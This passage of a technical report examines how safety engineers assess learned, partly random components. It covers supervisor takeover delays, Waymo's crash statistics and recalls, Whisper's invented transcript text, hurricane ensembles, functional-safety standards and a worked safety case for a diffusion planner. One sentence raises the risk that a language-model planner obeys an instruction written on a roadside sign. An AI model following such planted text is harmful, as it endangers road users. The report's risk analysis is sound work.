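A single program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the original average. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures, so discarding that one program could explain most of the drop in the average after voting, which Ron and colleagues take as strong evidence that voting is useful. The groups that still failed did so on about 416 inputs on average, close to the worst group's 419. Voting therefore removed most isolated faults but had almost no effect on the common one, as Eckhardt and Lee's theory would predict.

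The experiment used one specification, and its fixed programs differ from models that answer during operation. But a driving planner also has to interpret ambiguous situations, and planners from different companies may learn from similar data. An engineer who adds a second planner can expect protection against mistakes peculiar to the first, but very little protection in scenes that are hard for both. A radar-based brake is a better backup for a camera-based planner because it solves an easier problem in a different way.

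### Human supervisors

Like other guards, a person supervising a learned component must detect the danger, act in time and still have a safe action available. This is difficult because people need time to understand the situation and act (takeover time) and tend to trust a machine's output without checking it enough (automation bias).

The Uber car had a safety driver, but the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver had been looking at a phone before the crash. In principle, 5.6 seconds was enough time for an attentive driver to brake, but it was hard to stay attentive when the job was to watch a car that nearly always drove itself correctly.

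Barak Or's formula shows how delay affects stopping. The table applies it to a car moving at 12 metres per second and braking at 6 metres per second squared, with a 2-metre margin. The three-second human takeover time is an illustrative assumption.

| Who or what checks | Delay | Distance travelled before braking | Clear distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev as judge | 0.10 s | 1.2 m | 15 m |
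| Argus monitor | 0.365 s | 4.4 m | 18 m |
| Human supervisor | 3 s | 36 m | 50 m |
| DeepSeek as judge | 3.75 s | 45 m | 59 m |

If a child runs out 20 metres ahead, the first two could still stop the car in time, provided they recognised the danger, but the human supervisor could not. A remote supervisor would need even longer because the video link adds a delay. Supervision during operation is ineffective whenever taking over takes longer than the time between the first sign of danger and the last safe action. Wang and colleagues note that the standard levels of driving automation already reflect this, since from level 4 upwards the vehicle itself has to handle the fallback.

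When decisions are slower, a person can approve each action before it happens. For example, a doctor might review every dose that a language model recommends before a pump delivers it. The doctor has time to check, but a wrong dose may do such severe harm that very few can be missed. Suppose that one recommendation in 10,000 is dangerous and the tolerable rate is one in 10 million. The doctor would then have to catch 999 of every 1,000 dangerous doses. At 100 recommendations a day, a dangerous one would appear about once every 100 working days, after some 10,000 good ones, when automation bias is likely to be strong. Catching half of the dangerous doses would only halve the risk. A fixed upper limit on the dose, built into the pump, would stop the largest overdoses every time.

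Alarms can direct a supervisor's attention, but false alarms tempt the supervisor to dismiss later ones. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, even the most accurate monitor raised 25 alarms, 18 of them for safe paths.

People are more useful when a problem develops slowly and solving it takes judgement. In a nuclear power station, the shutdown system starts automatically, and expert operators may then help with the longer process of bringing the plant to a safe state.

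## Records from deployed systems: cars, clinics and weather forecasting

In trials of a guard or a planner, testers choose the scenes, so they can miss an important one. Everyday use includes scenes that nobody thought of, but the same scene rarely occurs twice, which makes it hard to tell a chance error from a fault that recurs under the same conditions. Self-driving cars have the most detailed public record because American operators must report their crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator.

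### Crash categories in California

In her 2026 paper, Cummings sorts the crashes of self-driving cars in California in 2023 into four categories.

| Category | Share of crashes | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Possible false detection | 50% | The car brakes hard for something that isn't there, and another vehicle hits it from behind |
| Unexpected action by others | 33% | Another road user does something the car did not predict |
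| Missed detection | 10% | The car hits a pole or a gate, or drives into a flooded road |
| Planning mistake | 7% | The car detects a cyclist but chooses a path that causes a collision |

Cummings infers the false detections from crashes in which a self-driving car braked hard and the vehicle behind ran into it. Nobody observed them directly. Self-driving cars are hit from behind in 50% of their crashes, compared with about 30% for human drivers, and she takes the difference as a sign that the cars brake for obstacles that do not exist. She writes that the cause is unknown, though some evidence points to shadows, and low sun may also contribute.

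Rear-end crashes can also make up a high share of crashes because other types have fallen further. Waymo, whose driverless taxis had covered 271 million miles by June 2026, publishes its crashes by type. Its cars had 88 injury crashes in which the front of one vehicle hit the rear of another, 48% fewer than Waymo would expect from human drivers over the same distance. Other types fell much more, with injury crashes between vehicles at intersections down 96%, for example. As a result, rear-end crashes made up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about 17% for human drivers. False braking may still have caused some of them, since cars that never braked without cause might have cut rear-end crashes by more than half.

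An operator could find out whether chance played a part in a particular case by running the recorded sensor data through the same software many times. Cummings complains that competing companies do not share what they learn from crashes, whereas shared accident reports helped airlines solve problems with cockpit automation in the 1990s.

Many failures in the other categories look repeatable. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and knocked her into the path of a self-driving Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her too, then pulled over to the kerb with her underneath, dragging her about six metres. Self-driving cars have no sensors that detect objects beneath them, so the same thing could have happened to anyone in her position. The only element of chance was the situation, as in Pai's formula for a fixed network.

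A system's design can also cause missed detections. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, cannot sense the depth of water. In April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to an impassable flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo later issued a recall because its cars might slow down for such water but not stop (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*).

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

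Waymo calculates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same 271 million miles, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. The human rates come from police records for passenger vehicles in the same cities, excluding freeways. Waymo adjusts them for the areas where its cars drive most, which matters because the human rate is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix.

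The two sets of records follow different reporting rules. Waymo must report any contact that causes damage, and in 41% of its reported collisions both vehicles' speeds changed by less than one mile an hour. Human drivers often don't report crashes, and NHTSA estimates that 32% of their injury crashes are never reported to police. Waymo raises the human rate to correct for this, which gives 3.77 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers and 0.67 for its own cars. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

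Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports on an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which analysed about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Overall, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, but in Austin their rate was higher. Waymo's own figure for Austin is 84% fewer injury crashes. Both Austin results may be right, since they cover different periods and different kinds of crash.

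Cummings objects to any claim that AI drives better than people, because remote staff help these cars when they get stuck. This distinction matters little to passengers or pedestrians, but engineers can't judge the reliability of the learned components from the crash rate alone, because it reflects the whole service, including its guards and remote staff. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have raised another limitation, that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped.

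There have been too few severe crashes to support strong claims. The 95% reduction compares about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths to the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had. The true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, even if the estimated human rate is exactly right. To show a rate below one death per billion miles, the cars would need to drive about three billion miles without a death, 11 times the distance they have driven so far.

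Those miles also come from many versions of the software, so a fault that arrives with an update may hardly show in the total.

### The school-bus recall

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. In September 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too early after stopping for such buses. Waymo explained why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

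The software already had a feature that kept the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August, Waymo released a version with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and moved on to clear the road. The feature had not caused this behaviour before, so testing it with the old predictions could not have revealed the fault.

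The fleet's earlier record could not reveal the fault either. Government Technology reports that Waymo's cars passed 100 million miles in July 2025, but they drove all of those miles before the faulty release.

The first known case occurred on 22 September, a few days after the release had reached most of the fleet. Nobody was hit, but police or other authorities issued 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, after noticing that the cars were passing buses more often. The company finished updating all 3,067 vehicles on 17 November, eight weeks after the first known case.

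Waymo's crash figures would not have included any of this, because passing a stopped school bus without touching anyone is not a crash. NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October because of media reports, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

Waymo describes a systematic failure, but whether a particular car moved off may still have been partly random. To estimate how random, an outsider would need to know how many times the cars waited correctly in the same situation, and Waymo's filing does not include this number.

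After the update, a Waymo car passed another school bus in Austin, but for a different reason. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes the incident on the morning of 12 January. The car, which was empty, was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car passed the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

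The car was stopped in a safe place and moved because the assistant gave a wrong answer, so reaction time, the usual problem with human supervision, was not a factor. A different assistant might well have answered correctly, which makes it more reasonable to call this failure random than the one in the recall. But the design let a single wrong answer release the car, and that flaw would remain whoever was answering.

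### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo had trouble with freeway construction zones through most of 2026. The table draws on NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) for the first recall and on Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) for the second.

| Date in 2026 | Known entries into closed lanes or construction zones | What Waymo did next |
|---|---|---|
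| 11 April | 1, in Phoenix | Began a review on 20 April |
| 19 April | 5, in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures |
| 18 May | 7, in the San Francisco Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving again, and updated all driverless cars by 29 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Updated the software on 6 November |
| 9 November | 3, in the San Francisco Bay Area | Stopped freeway rides nationwide |

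The entries came in clusters. If the 13 in April and May had been independent and equally likely on each of the 38 days from the first to the last, the chance of seven or more falling on the same day would have been about one in two million. The cars must have had something in common, such as running the same software and reaching the same closure. A shared cause like this can affect a whole fleet at once, as when 10,000 vehicles pass the same new temporary sign in one morning.

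However, clustering does not show that the software was deterministic. A planner that randomly entered a confusing closure 60% of the time would also produce many entries on the same day. Knowing how many Waymo cars drove past each closure correctly would help to distinguish the two cases. If all seven cars that reached a closure entered it, the fault would look nearly certain to recur there. If only seven of 700 cars entered it, something that varied between cars or moments must have mattered, perhaps a random draw or the position of a lorry that hid the cones.

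The published causes are also vague. In its NHTSA filing for the first recall, Waymo attributed the May entries to cars that put too much weight on avoiding other dangers on the freeway, did not recognise the construction zone, or both. A car that recognises the closure and drives in anyway has a planning problem, which better cone detection would not fix. The June update addressed both faults and also made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone.

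Waymo's cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn. On 6 November, Waymo changed its software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that three cars drove into coned-off lanes only days later. Another car then tried to get around police who were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. A department spokesperson told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*) that it did so because of "recurring incursions" into zones where people were working, despite the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents.

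California acted on a recurring hazard, although Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn entries. A regulator that waited for enough injuries to calculate a rate would have had no basis to act. Acting earlier seems right when the people exposed are road workers with little protection.

The recall on closed lanes covers 4,488 vehicles and had no permanent remedy by the end of November. For now, Waymo keeps the cars off freeways. In the earlier formula for the rate of harm, this sets the exposure to freeway closures to zero without changing how the software would behave in one. A second recall, for cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, already had a software fix when Waymo filed it.

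### Generative models in cars on the road

It is unclear which cars contain language or diffusion models, which limits what we can learn about those models from these histories. In the 2025 paper, Cummings wrote that self-driving cars did not contain generative AI, "at least for now". That is no longer true of the whole industry. In December 2025, Waymo described a large driving model in *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving*. One part is a vision-language model, trained with the help of Google's Gemini, that interprets unusual scenes. Another part predicts how other road users will move and generates paths for the car. Waymo's vehicles run smaller models trained to imitate the large ones.

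In 2025, the Chinese carmaker Li Auto went further and began offering a vision-language-action model in cars that people can buy. The company says a diffusion model produces the car's path. A human driver has to supervise the system.

Generative methods are now used in cars on public roads, but the recall filings do not connect any of Waymo's faults to them or cover whether the cars' software draws random numbers when it chooses a path. The California crashes of 2023 are even weaker evidence about generative models, since they happened before most of this development. The car records do show that large fleets with learned components have had faults that recurred under similar conditions, and Waymo explained the best-documented one without mentioning chance.

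### Language models in clinics

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) reports the largest early field study of a language model advising clinicians. The study compared 39,849 patient visits at 15 Nairobi clinics run by Penda Health, a Kenyan company. Some clinicians had AI Consult, a tool that used an OpenAI model, and others did not. OpenAI helped run the study.

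As the clinician filled in the patient's record, the tool checked the entries in the background and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Red meant a possible serious error, and the clinician had to look at the advice but could reject it. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Patients' own reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the two groups.

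The 16% and 13% figures measure the combined performance of clinicians and model, so they can't be used to determine how often the model gave bad advice or whether it would have given the same advice twice. Bad advice was less dangerous because it went to a clinician. If the model missed a mistake, the clinician was no worse off than without the tool, unless the tool had made the clinician less careful. A false alarm took some time. A random component is much safer in this advisory role than it would be converting prescriptions into pump settings.

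Medical transcription gives the model more direct influence, because its text may become the patient's record. Cummings places this use in the high-risk part of her chart, citing *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke and colleagues, 2024). *Careless Whisper* tested OpenAI's speech recognition model, Whisper, on recorded interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and with a comparison group. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Roughly 38% of these inventions were potentially harmful, for example by adding violence or false information. One named a nonexistent drug, "hyperactivated antibiotics".

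Both a recurring trigger and randomness seem to contribute to these errors. Whisper invented more words in recordings with longer pauses, which affects people who speak slowly more than others. But the invented words often changed when Whisper transcribed the same recording again, so Koenecke and colleagues found them by comparing transcripts from separate runs. The comparison would have missed a sentence that the model invented every time.

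The test recordings did not come from medical appointments, so the 1% does not estimate the rate in hospitals. The Associated Press reported in October 2024 that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had begun to use a transcription tool that Nabla had built on Whisper. The tool deleted the original audio, which Nabla said was for data safety. Without the audio, a doctor who doubts a sentence in the record can check it only against memory, and nobody can later measure how many sentences the model invented.

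### Hurricane forecasts

Google DeepMind's hurricane model, which forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center use, is deliberately random. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet et al., 2025) describes the method. A neural network predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from its recent state. At each step, the program draws 32 random numbers from a bell curve and feeds them into the whole network, so that one draw changes the predicted weather everywhere in a consistent way. The program then uses the prediction as the next input and repeats the process to forecast up to 15 days ahead.

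Rerunning the model from the same data with new random numbers gives another possible future. DeepMind's public version generates 50 of them, and meteorologists call such a set an ensemble.

Training rewards the right amount of spread. Let $X$ and $X'$ be two independent forecasts of some quantity from the same starting data, and $y$ what then happens. The network learns to minimise a standard measure called the continuous ranked probability score:

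$$\text{CRPS} = \mathbb{E}|X - y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|X - X'|$$

The first term is the average error, and the second lowers the score when forecasts differ from each other. Suppose that a storm is equally likely to come ashore 100 kilometres north or 100 kilometres south of a city. A model that always predicts landfall at the city is wrong by 100 kilometres each time, so its score is 100. A model that picks north or south at random also has an average error of 100 kilometres, but its forecasts differ from each other by 100 kilometres on average, so it gets a better (lower) score of 50.

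If the storm were certain to go north, the random model would still score 50, while a model that always predicted north would score 0. Randomness therefore improves the score only where the outcome is uncertain.

A forecaster can judge the risk directly from the spread of the tracks. If 48 of the 50 tracks come ashore within a short stretch of coast, a warning for that stretch is easy to justify. If 30 tracks turn out to sea and 20 hit a city, the forecast risk to the city is about 40%, which may be enough to start moving hospital patients. The average of the 50 tracks would be a poor guide in that case, because it could run between the two groups, where none of the tracks go.

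These probabilities are easier to check than those of a driving planner, because the outcome of every forecast is known within days. Over many cases in which 20% of the predicted tracks hit a place, the storm should hit that place about one time in five. Average errors are also easy to measure. For the 2025 Atlantic season, the hurricane researcher Brian McNoldy calculated that DeepMind's five-day forecasts missed a storm's position by about 165 nautical miles on average, compared with about 360 for the US government's main global model. But a season has few storms, and very few that strengthen rapidly just before they reach land.

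The spread can also mislead forecasters. If the network has learned something wrong about a type of storm, all 50 tracks may shift in the same direction, and their agreement will make the forecast look more certain than it is. Voting among samples from one language model has the same weakness. Forecasters have some protection because they also consult physics-based models, whose errors have different causes, and because a person decides what to publish.

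The stakes in hurricane forecasting are as high as in driving, but a single random draw doesn't automatically cause anything irreversible. A car's designer could use randomness in a similar way, to predict the movements of other road users. The software might draw 50 possible movements for a cyclist and slow the car if any of them crossed its path. But a swerve with a probability of 1% would be missing from all 50 draws about 60% of the time, so the designer would need more draws or a fixed minimum distance from every cyclist.

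## Expert judgement: standards, safety cases and regulators

A system has no operating record before it is deployed, so engineers and regulators have to decide how much other evidence of safety is enough. They base that decision largely on standards, which committees of experts write and national bodies vote on. A company applies the standards to its own system, and a certification body or regulator reviews the result.

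### From severity to required evidence

The basic standard for electronic safety systems is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). An engineer who follows it first works out how badly each hazard could hurt people and how often it could arise. A safety function is something the system does to prevent a particular hazard, such as braking before a collision. The hazard's severity and frequency determine how reliable the function must be, which the standard expresses as a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4.

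| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, if the function is in frequent or constant use | Chance of failure when needed, if that is at most once a year | Failure-free hours needed to show the hourly limit by testing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 300,000 |
| SIL 2 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3 million |
| SIL 3 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 30 million |
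| SIL 4 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 300 million |

The last column applies the rule of three to the upper end of each hourly band. The limit of $10^{-7}$ harmful episodes an hour in the earlier planner example corresponds to SIL 3. A hundred test vehicles running day and night would need about four months to support SIL 1 by testing alone, and 34 years to support SIL 3.

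In practice, engineers calculate these rates only for random hardware failures, and the level determines which development methods they must use against systematic ones. The car industry's version, ISO 26262, works similarly. Engineers score each hazard for severity, exposure, and how easily the driver or others could still prevent harm, then combine the scores into a level from A to D. A swerve into fast oncoming traffic would get the highest score on all three, and so level D. A scrape in a car park may score so low that ordinary quality management is enough. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) explains that the level determines whether the standard marks a method as highly recommended, recommended, or neither recommended nor discouraged.

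*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* points out that engineers treat a control system as a black box when they set its integrity level, so they can do the same for an AI system. It concludes that self-driving cars and nursing robots that give medicine need an integrity level, while assistance systems that a human can always override normally do not. That condition is hard to meet. For example, a supervisor who needs three seconds to take over a car cannot override it in time when a child runs out 20 metres ahead.

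### Why a learned component fits neither route

Failure-rate calculations for hardware are unsuitable for a non-deterministic planner. They work for parts such as bearings because a rate measured on one bearing applies to others of the same type under similar loads. A planner's failure rate depends on the scenes it encounters, so a rate measured in one city may be wrong in another. Replacing the computer also does not restore the planner to good condition.

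A learned component does not fit the development methods either. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) repeats IEC 61508's definition of a systematic failure as one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause". Suppose a planner swerves at a particular junction one time in ten. The cause lies in its training, but the failure does not follow every time, and no engineer can find the faulty line and correct it. Retraining might remove the swerve but introduce a different error elsewhere. The usual methods also start from a specification and trace each requirement into the code, but nobody can write a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like. ISO/IEC notes that machine learning developers rely less on specifications and more on data.

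*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) therefore proposes replacing the fixed list of methods for each level. The developer would choose measures for the particular system and argue in an assurance case, a broader term for a safety case, that they are sufficient. The project behind the proposal discussed it with experts from industry, German accident insurers and standards committees. The proposal seems sensible, but it would leave much more to the reviewer, who could no longer compare the developer's work with a list.

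### General functional safety

The second edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, is still in force and hardly mentions AI. *AI at work* (2021) found that it classes AI for error correction as "neither recommended nor not recommended" at SIL 1. The standard advises against it at the three higher levels. This entry covers only AI that corrects faults, but it is an example of a standard restricting AI more where failures would be more severe. According to ISO/IEC, other established safety standards do not cover AI, and some forbid it.

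ISO/IEC's 2024 document is a technical report, so it offers guidance and sets no requirements. It divides AI technology into three classes. Engineers can assess class I with existing safety standards, but class II requires additional methods, which are available. Nobody has yet identified sufficient methods for class III.

A third edition of the standard will use these classes. Voting closed on 13 November 2026 on its first part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), which the IEC had not yet published. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date. In the 2025 draft of Part 1 that the British standards body BSI put out for comment, the standard applies to class I software, and to class II software together with a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Class III appears only in a note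 about the hardware that runs it. The draft scope of Part 3, on software, is less clear because BSI's text lists all three classes in one sentence without stating any difference in treatment. TS 22440 is also unfinished. Its third part, which contains worked examples, was still a committee draft in April 2026.

A large language model that steers a vehicle directly would probably belong to class III, so it would have no agreed route to any integrity level. The same model could still propose paths for a conventional guard to check, as in the Simplex pattern, because engineers can assess the guard by itself. ISO/IEC's report and BSI's outline of TS 22440 both cover this arrangement.

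ISO/IEC describes well-tested behaviour as "ideally deterministic and repeatable", in a remark about models that keep learning in use and so drift from the version engineers tested. A planner that samples at random but has fixed weights does not drift in this way, because its probabilities for a given scene stay the same. Seeded sampling would make the planner fully repeatable, but it would still produce the same bad plans.

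### Road vehicles

ISO 26262 deals with faults, but a learned component can cause a crash when nothing is faulty in that sense, for example when low sun blinds a camera that is working as designed. ISO 21448 covers such cases. Engineers using it classify driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are safe, then try to shrink the unsafe groups until the remaining risk is acceptable.

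ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies these ideas to AI in vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which needs less agreement than a full standard. ISO's draft included a section on how to use ISO 26262 for AI systems. In February 2026, ISO registered proposals for separate parts on definitions and on general requirements (ISO, 2026). UL 4600, an American standard for vehicles without a human driver, requires an independently assessed safety case. The standard sets no maximum crash rate, so the developer must choose and defend one.

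These documents allow learned components and do not rule out random ones. Their criteria concern how a vehicle behaves across many scenarios, not whether it repeats an output exactly. But random sampling makes it harder to sort scenes into safe and unsafe. A planner that fails in a scene one time in ten will pass a single run 90% of the time, and an engineer might then list the scene as safe. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate in that scene is below 1%, the engineer would need 299 runs without a failure. Such repeats are essential for a claim about one particular scene, though they add little to a claim about new ones.

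### Aviation

EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, groups AI by how much it does without a person. Level 0 processes information with no link to decisions, level 1 assists people, level 2 acts under human oversight, and level 3 may leave people little or no chance to intervene during operation. The evidence required increases with the risk and with how far people rely on the output. A tool may need no formal qualification if somebody independently verifies everything it produces. For example, an airline could use a language model to draft maintenance instructions with little formality if engineers check every line, but not if mechanics receive the instructions unchecked.

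EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for AI in aviation in November 2025. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, they give the industry technical guidance in line with the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA published a draft concept paper, which is guidance and not yet law, that adds level 3 AI, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. Comments were due by 12 August. EASA also listed large language models among the emerging technologies for discussion at an event in September 2026. The industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE have planned the first version of their joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, around models trained by supervised learning before use. That might include a diffusion planner trained once on recorded flights, but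 it would not include a general-purpose language model.

EASA's list of expected evidence includes performance, robustness, generalisation (working well on data outside the training set) and configuration control (keeping track of which version is flying). It does not include identical outputs for identical inputs. The pilots' association ECA takes a stricter position in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, where it calls systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or trace their decisions. Because ECA objects to opacity, its position would exclude a large deterministic network as well as a non-deterministic one.

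### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, and generally requires the most evidence for class III. It has no general ban on generative AI and judges a device by its intended use. In November 2024, it convened an advisory committee to discuss how to evaluate devices that use generative AI before and after they reach the market.

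American law also exempts some software that advises clinicians, provided that they can review the basis of each recommendation for themselves. A language model that suggests a dose and gives its reasons to a doctor might qualify, but one that sets the pump would not. The difference is who acts on the output, and it would be the same for a deterministic model.

Makers of medical laboratory tests run the same sample many times and report how much the results differ. Developers could test a language model that recommends treatment in the same way, as Cai and colleagues did for triage, and report the share of cases in which the recommendation changes. They would still need to measure separately how often the recommendation is wrong.

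### The BIG argument

When no standard lists the right methods for a component, the safety case has to justify the choice. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York, 2025) proposes a structure for this. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The top-level argument is an ethical one about who benefits from the system and who bears the risk. The next level argues that the whole system is safe, both inside and outside its intended conditions. This is supported by arguments about the individual models, with separate templates for single-purpose and general-purpose models.

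One of their examples shows how a system-level hazard becomes a requirement on a model. A model had learned to recommend doses of a drug that raises blood pressure in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Abrupt changes in dose can harm these patients. The model recommended a large change in 35% of cases, while clinicians had made one in 3% of the same cases. The developers then retrained the model with information about the size of each change and a penalty for large ones, and the figure fell to 8%. Nobody treated patients with either version in this comparison, so it shows that the model's behaviour changed, but not that patients would have done better.

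Habli and colleagues also say that using a runtime monitor to limit the output of a drone's AI stabiliser lowers the risk of collision, so engineers may need less evidence about the AI itself. They warn that monitoring an image classifier is harder, because during operation there is usually no correct answer to compare its output with.

### A safety case for the random planner

Suppose a company wants to run 100 driverless taxis with a diffusion planner and a radar-based guard. Its top claim is that on mapped city streets in daylight, each taxi will cause fewer than one harmful collision in 10 million hours. By a "dangerous run" we mean a run of bad plans that would end in a collision if the guard did nothing. The case multiplies two limits:

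$$10^{-3}\ \text{dangerous runs per hour} \times 10^{-4}\ \text{missed by the guard} = 10^{-7}\ \text{collisions per hour}$$

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The planner starts fewer than one dangerous run in 1,000 hours | 3,000 hours of driving on representative routes, with the final sampling settings and no dangerous run |
| The guard misses fewer than one dangerous run in 10,000 | A proof about the braking rule, brake tests on wet and dry roads, and 30,000 different staged scenes without a miss |
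| The operator will notice within a day if dangerous runs become ten times as common | Daily counts of the guard's interventions, and drills in which staff withdraw the fleet |
| The taxi stops safely when it leaves its intended conditions | Trials of how it detects snow and darkness, and of how it pulls over |

If the company has 95% confidence in each of the two limits, it can be at least 90% confident that both hold.

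The claim about monitoring can be checked with arithmetic. If each taxi drives ten hours a day, the fleet drives 1,000 hours a day and should have at most about one dangerous run in that time. Suppose the operator withdraws the fleet after five dangerous runs in one day, not counting false alarms. At an average of one a day, chance alone would cause a withdrawal about once in nine months. If a software update made dangerous runs ten times as common, the count would reach five on 97% of days. Waiting for collisions would take far longer, since even at ten times the permitted rate the fleet would have only one collision in about 1,000 days.

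The ethical argument in the BIG structure also has to cover people such as road workers, who may face the risk without ever riding in the taxis. If the developers built the planner from a general-purpose language model, the structure would also require them to argue that the model's other abilities cause no harm, for instance that it will not obey an instruction somebody has written on a roadside sign.

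The whole case could fail because the multiplication assumes that the guard performs as well in real dangerous runs as in staged ones. Most real ones may happen where a parked lorry hides a pedestrian from both the camera and the radar. If the guard misses one in 100 of those, the taxis will cause $10^{-5}$ collisions an hour, 100 times the limit.

The company could try to settle this by counting the guard's misses in real dangerous runs. It would need about 30,000 such runs, which at one per 1,000 hours would take 30 million hours, exactly as long as testing the top claim directly. Splitting the claim in two therefore saves testing only if experts accept, for reasons other than counting misses, that the staged scenes resemble the real ones. Habli and colleagues provide for this by attaching a separate "confidence argument" to steps on which the case depends. Here that argument might draw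 on a study of how the planner fails, and on staged scenes with hidden pedestrians in particular.

### Quantified risk or safety margins

Some specialists doubt that such numbers are worth calculating for language models. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, start from the usual formula for total risk,

$$R = \sum_{i \in W} f_i\, c_i$$

where $W$ is the set of possible adverse events, $f_i$ is how often event $i$ happens in a year, and $c_i$ is the harm it does. They argue that nobody can list all the events for a system built on a language model, let alone estimate how often each will occur. If the list omits a common event, more precise figures for the others do not help. Attackers make this worse, since they look for whatever the defender has overlooked.

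They recommend strategies that do not depend on probabilities, from a catalogue of more than 100. Engineers build lifts to carry much more than the expected load, so they do not have to predict every load exactly. Similarly, a designer could put several different filters around a language model, or have it hand over to a person when something looks abnormal. The evidence for the catalogue is thin. In a project to reduce a language model's hallucinations, reviewers judged 15% of the strategies highly promising and new to the project, and the team had already considered or used another 31%. This suggests the catalogue is a good source of ideas, but the reviewers' judgements do not measure any reduction in risk.

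In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West argue that a system cannot count as safe until society has agreed how much risk it will accept. They write mainly about military AI and draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis. For nuclear power, Starr recommended an upper limit of about one death a year per 10,000 people, similar to the risks of everyday life. He thought technologists in a democracy should measure risks and leave the choice of limit to others. Khlaaf and Myers West fear that without an agreed limit, AI companies will in effect set their own. They also reject average human performance as the limit, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. On this view, Waymo's comparison with human drivers would not settle whether its cars are safe.

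A limit can be set for the whole system without setting failure rates for its parts. Khlaaf rejected such rates for AI in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, but still rated hazards by severity and likelihood. In one example, about biased text from a language model, the likelihood is given as a range from one in 1,000 to one in ten. A range that wide is much easier to support than a single figure, but it would be of little use for a limit of $10^{-7}$ an hour.

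A fault tree is a diagram that combines the probabilities of small failures into the probability of an accident. In *Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens*, Rob Alexander (2026), who lectures at York, calls the validity of the final figure "deeply questionable" in many cases, even for conventional systems. He thinks the value lies in what engineers learn while they build the tree. The taxi example supports this, because its figure of $10^{-7}$ is less useful than the finding that safety depends mainly on how the guard handles hidden pedestrians.

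A designer needs both approaches. A fixed maximum dose in a pump works no matter how often the language model makes a mistake, so it is a good first measure when there is little data. But somebody has to choose the maximum from data about the drug, and the model can still recommend a wrong dose below it. The hospital needs an estimate of how often that happens, and a limit to compare it with, to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

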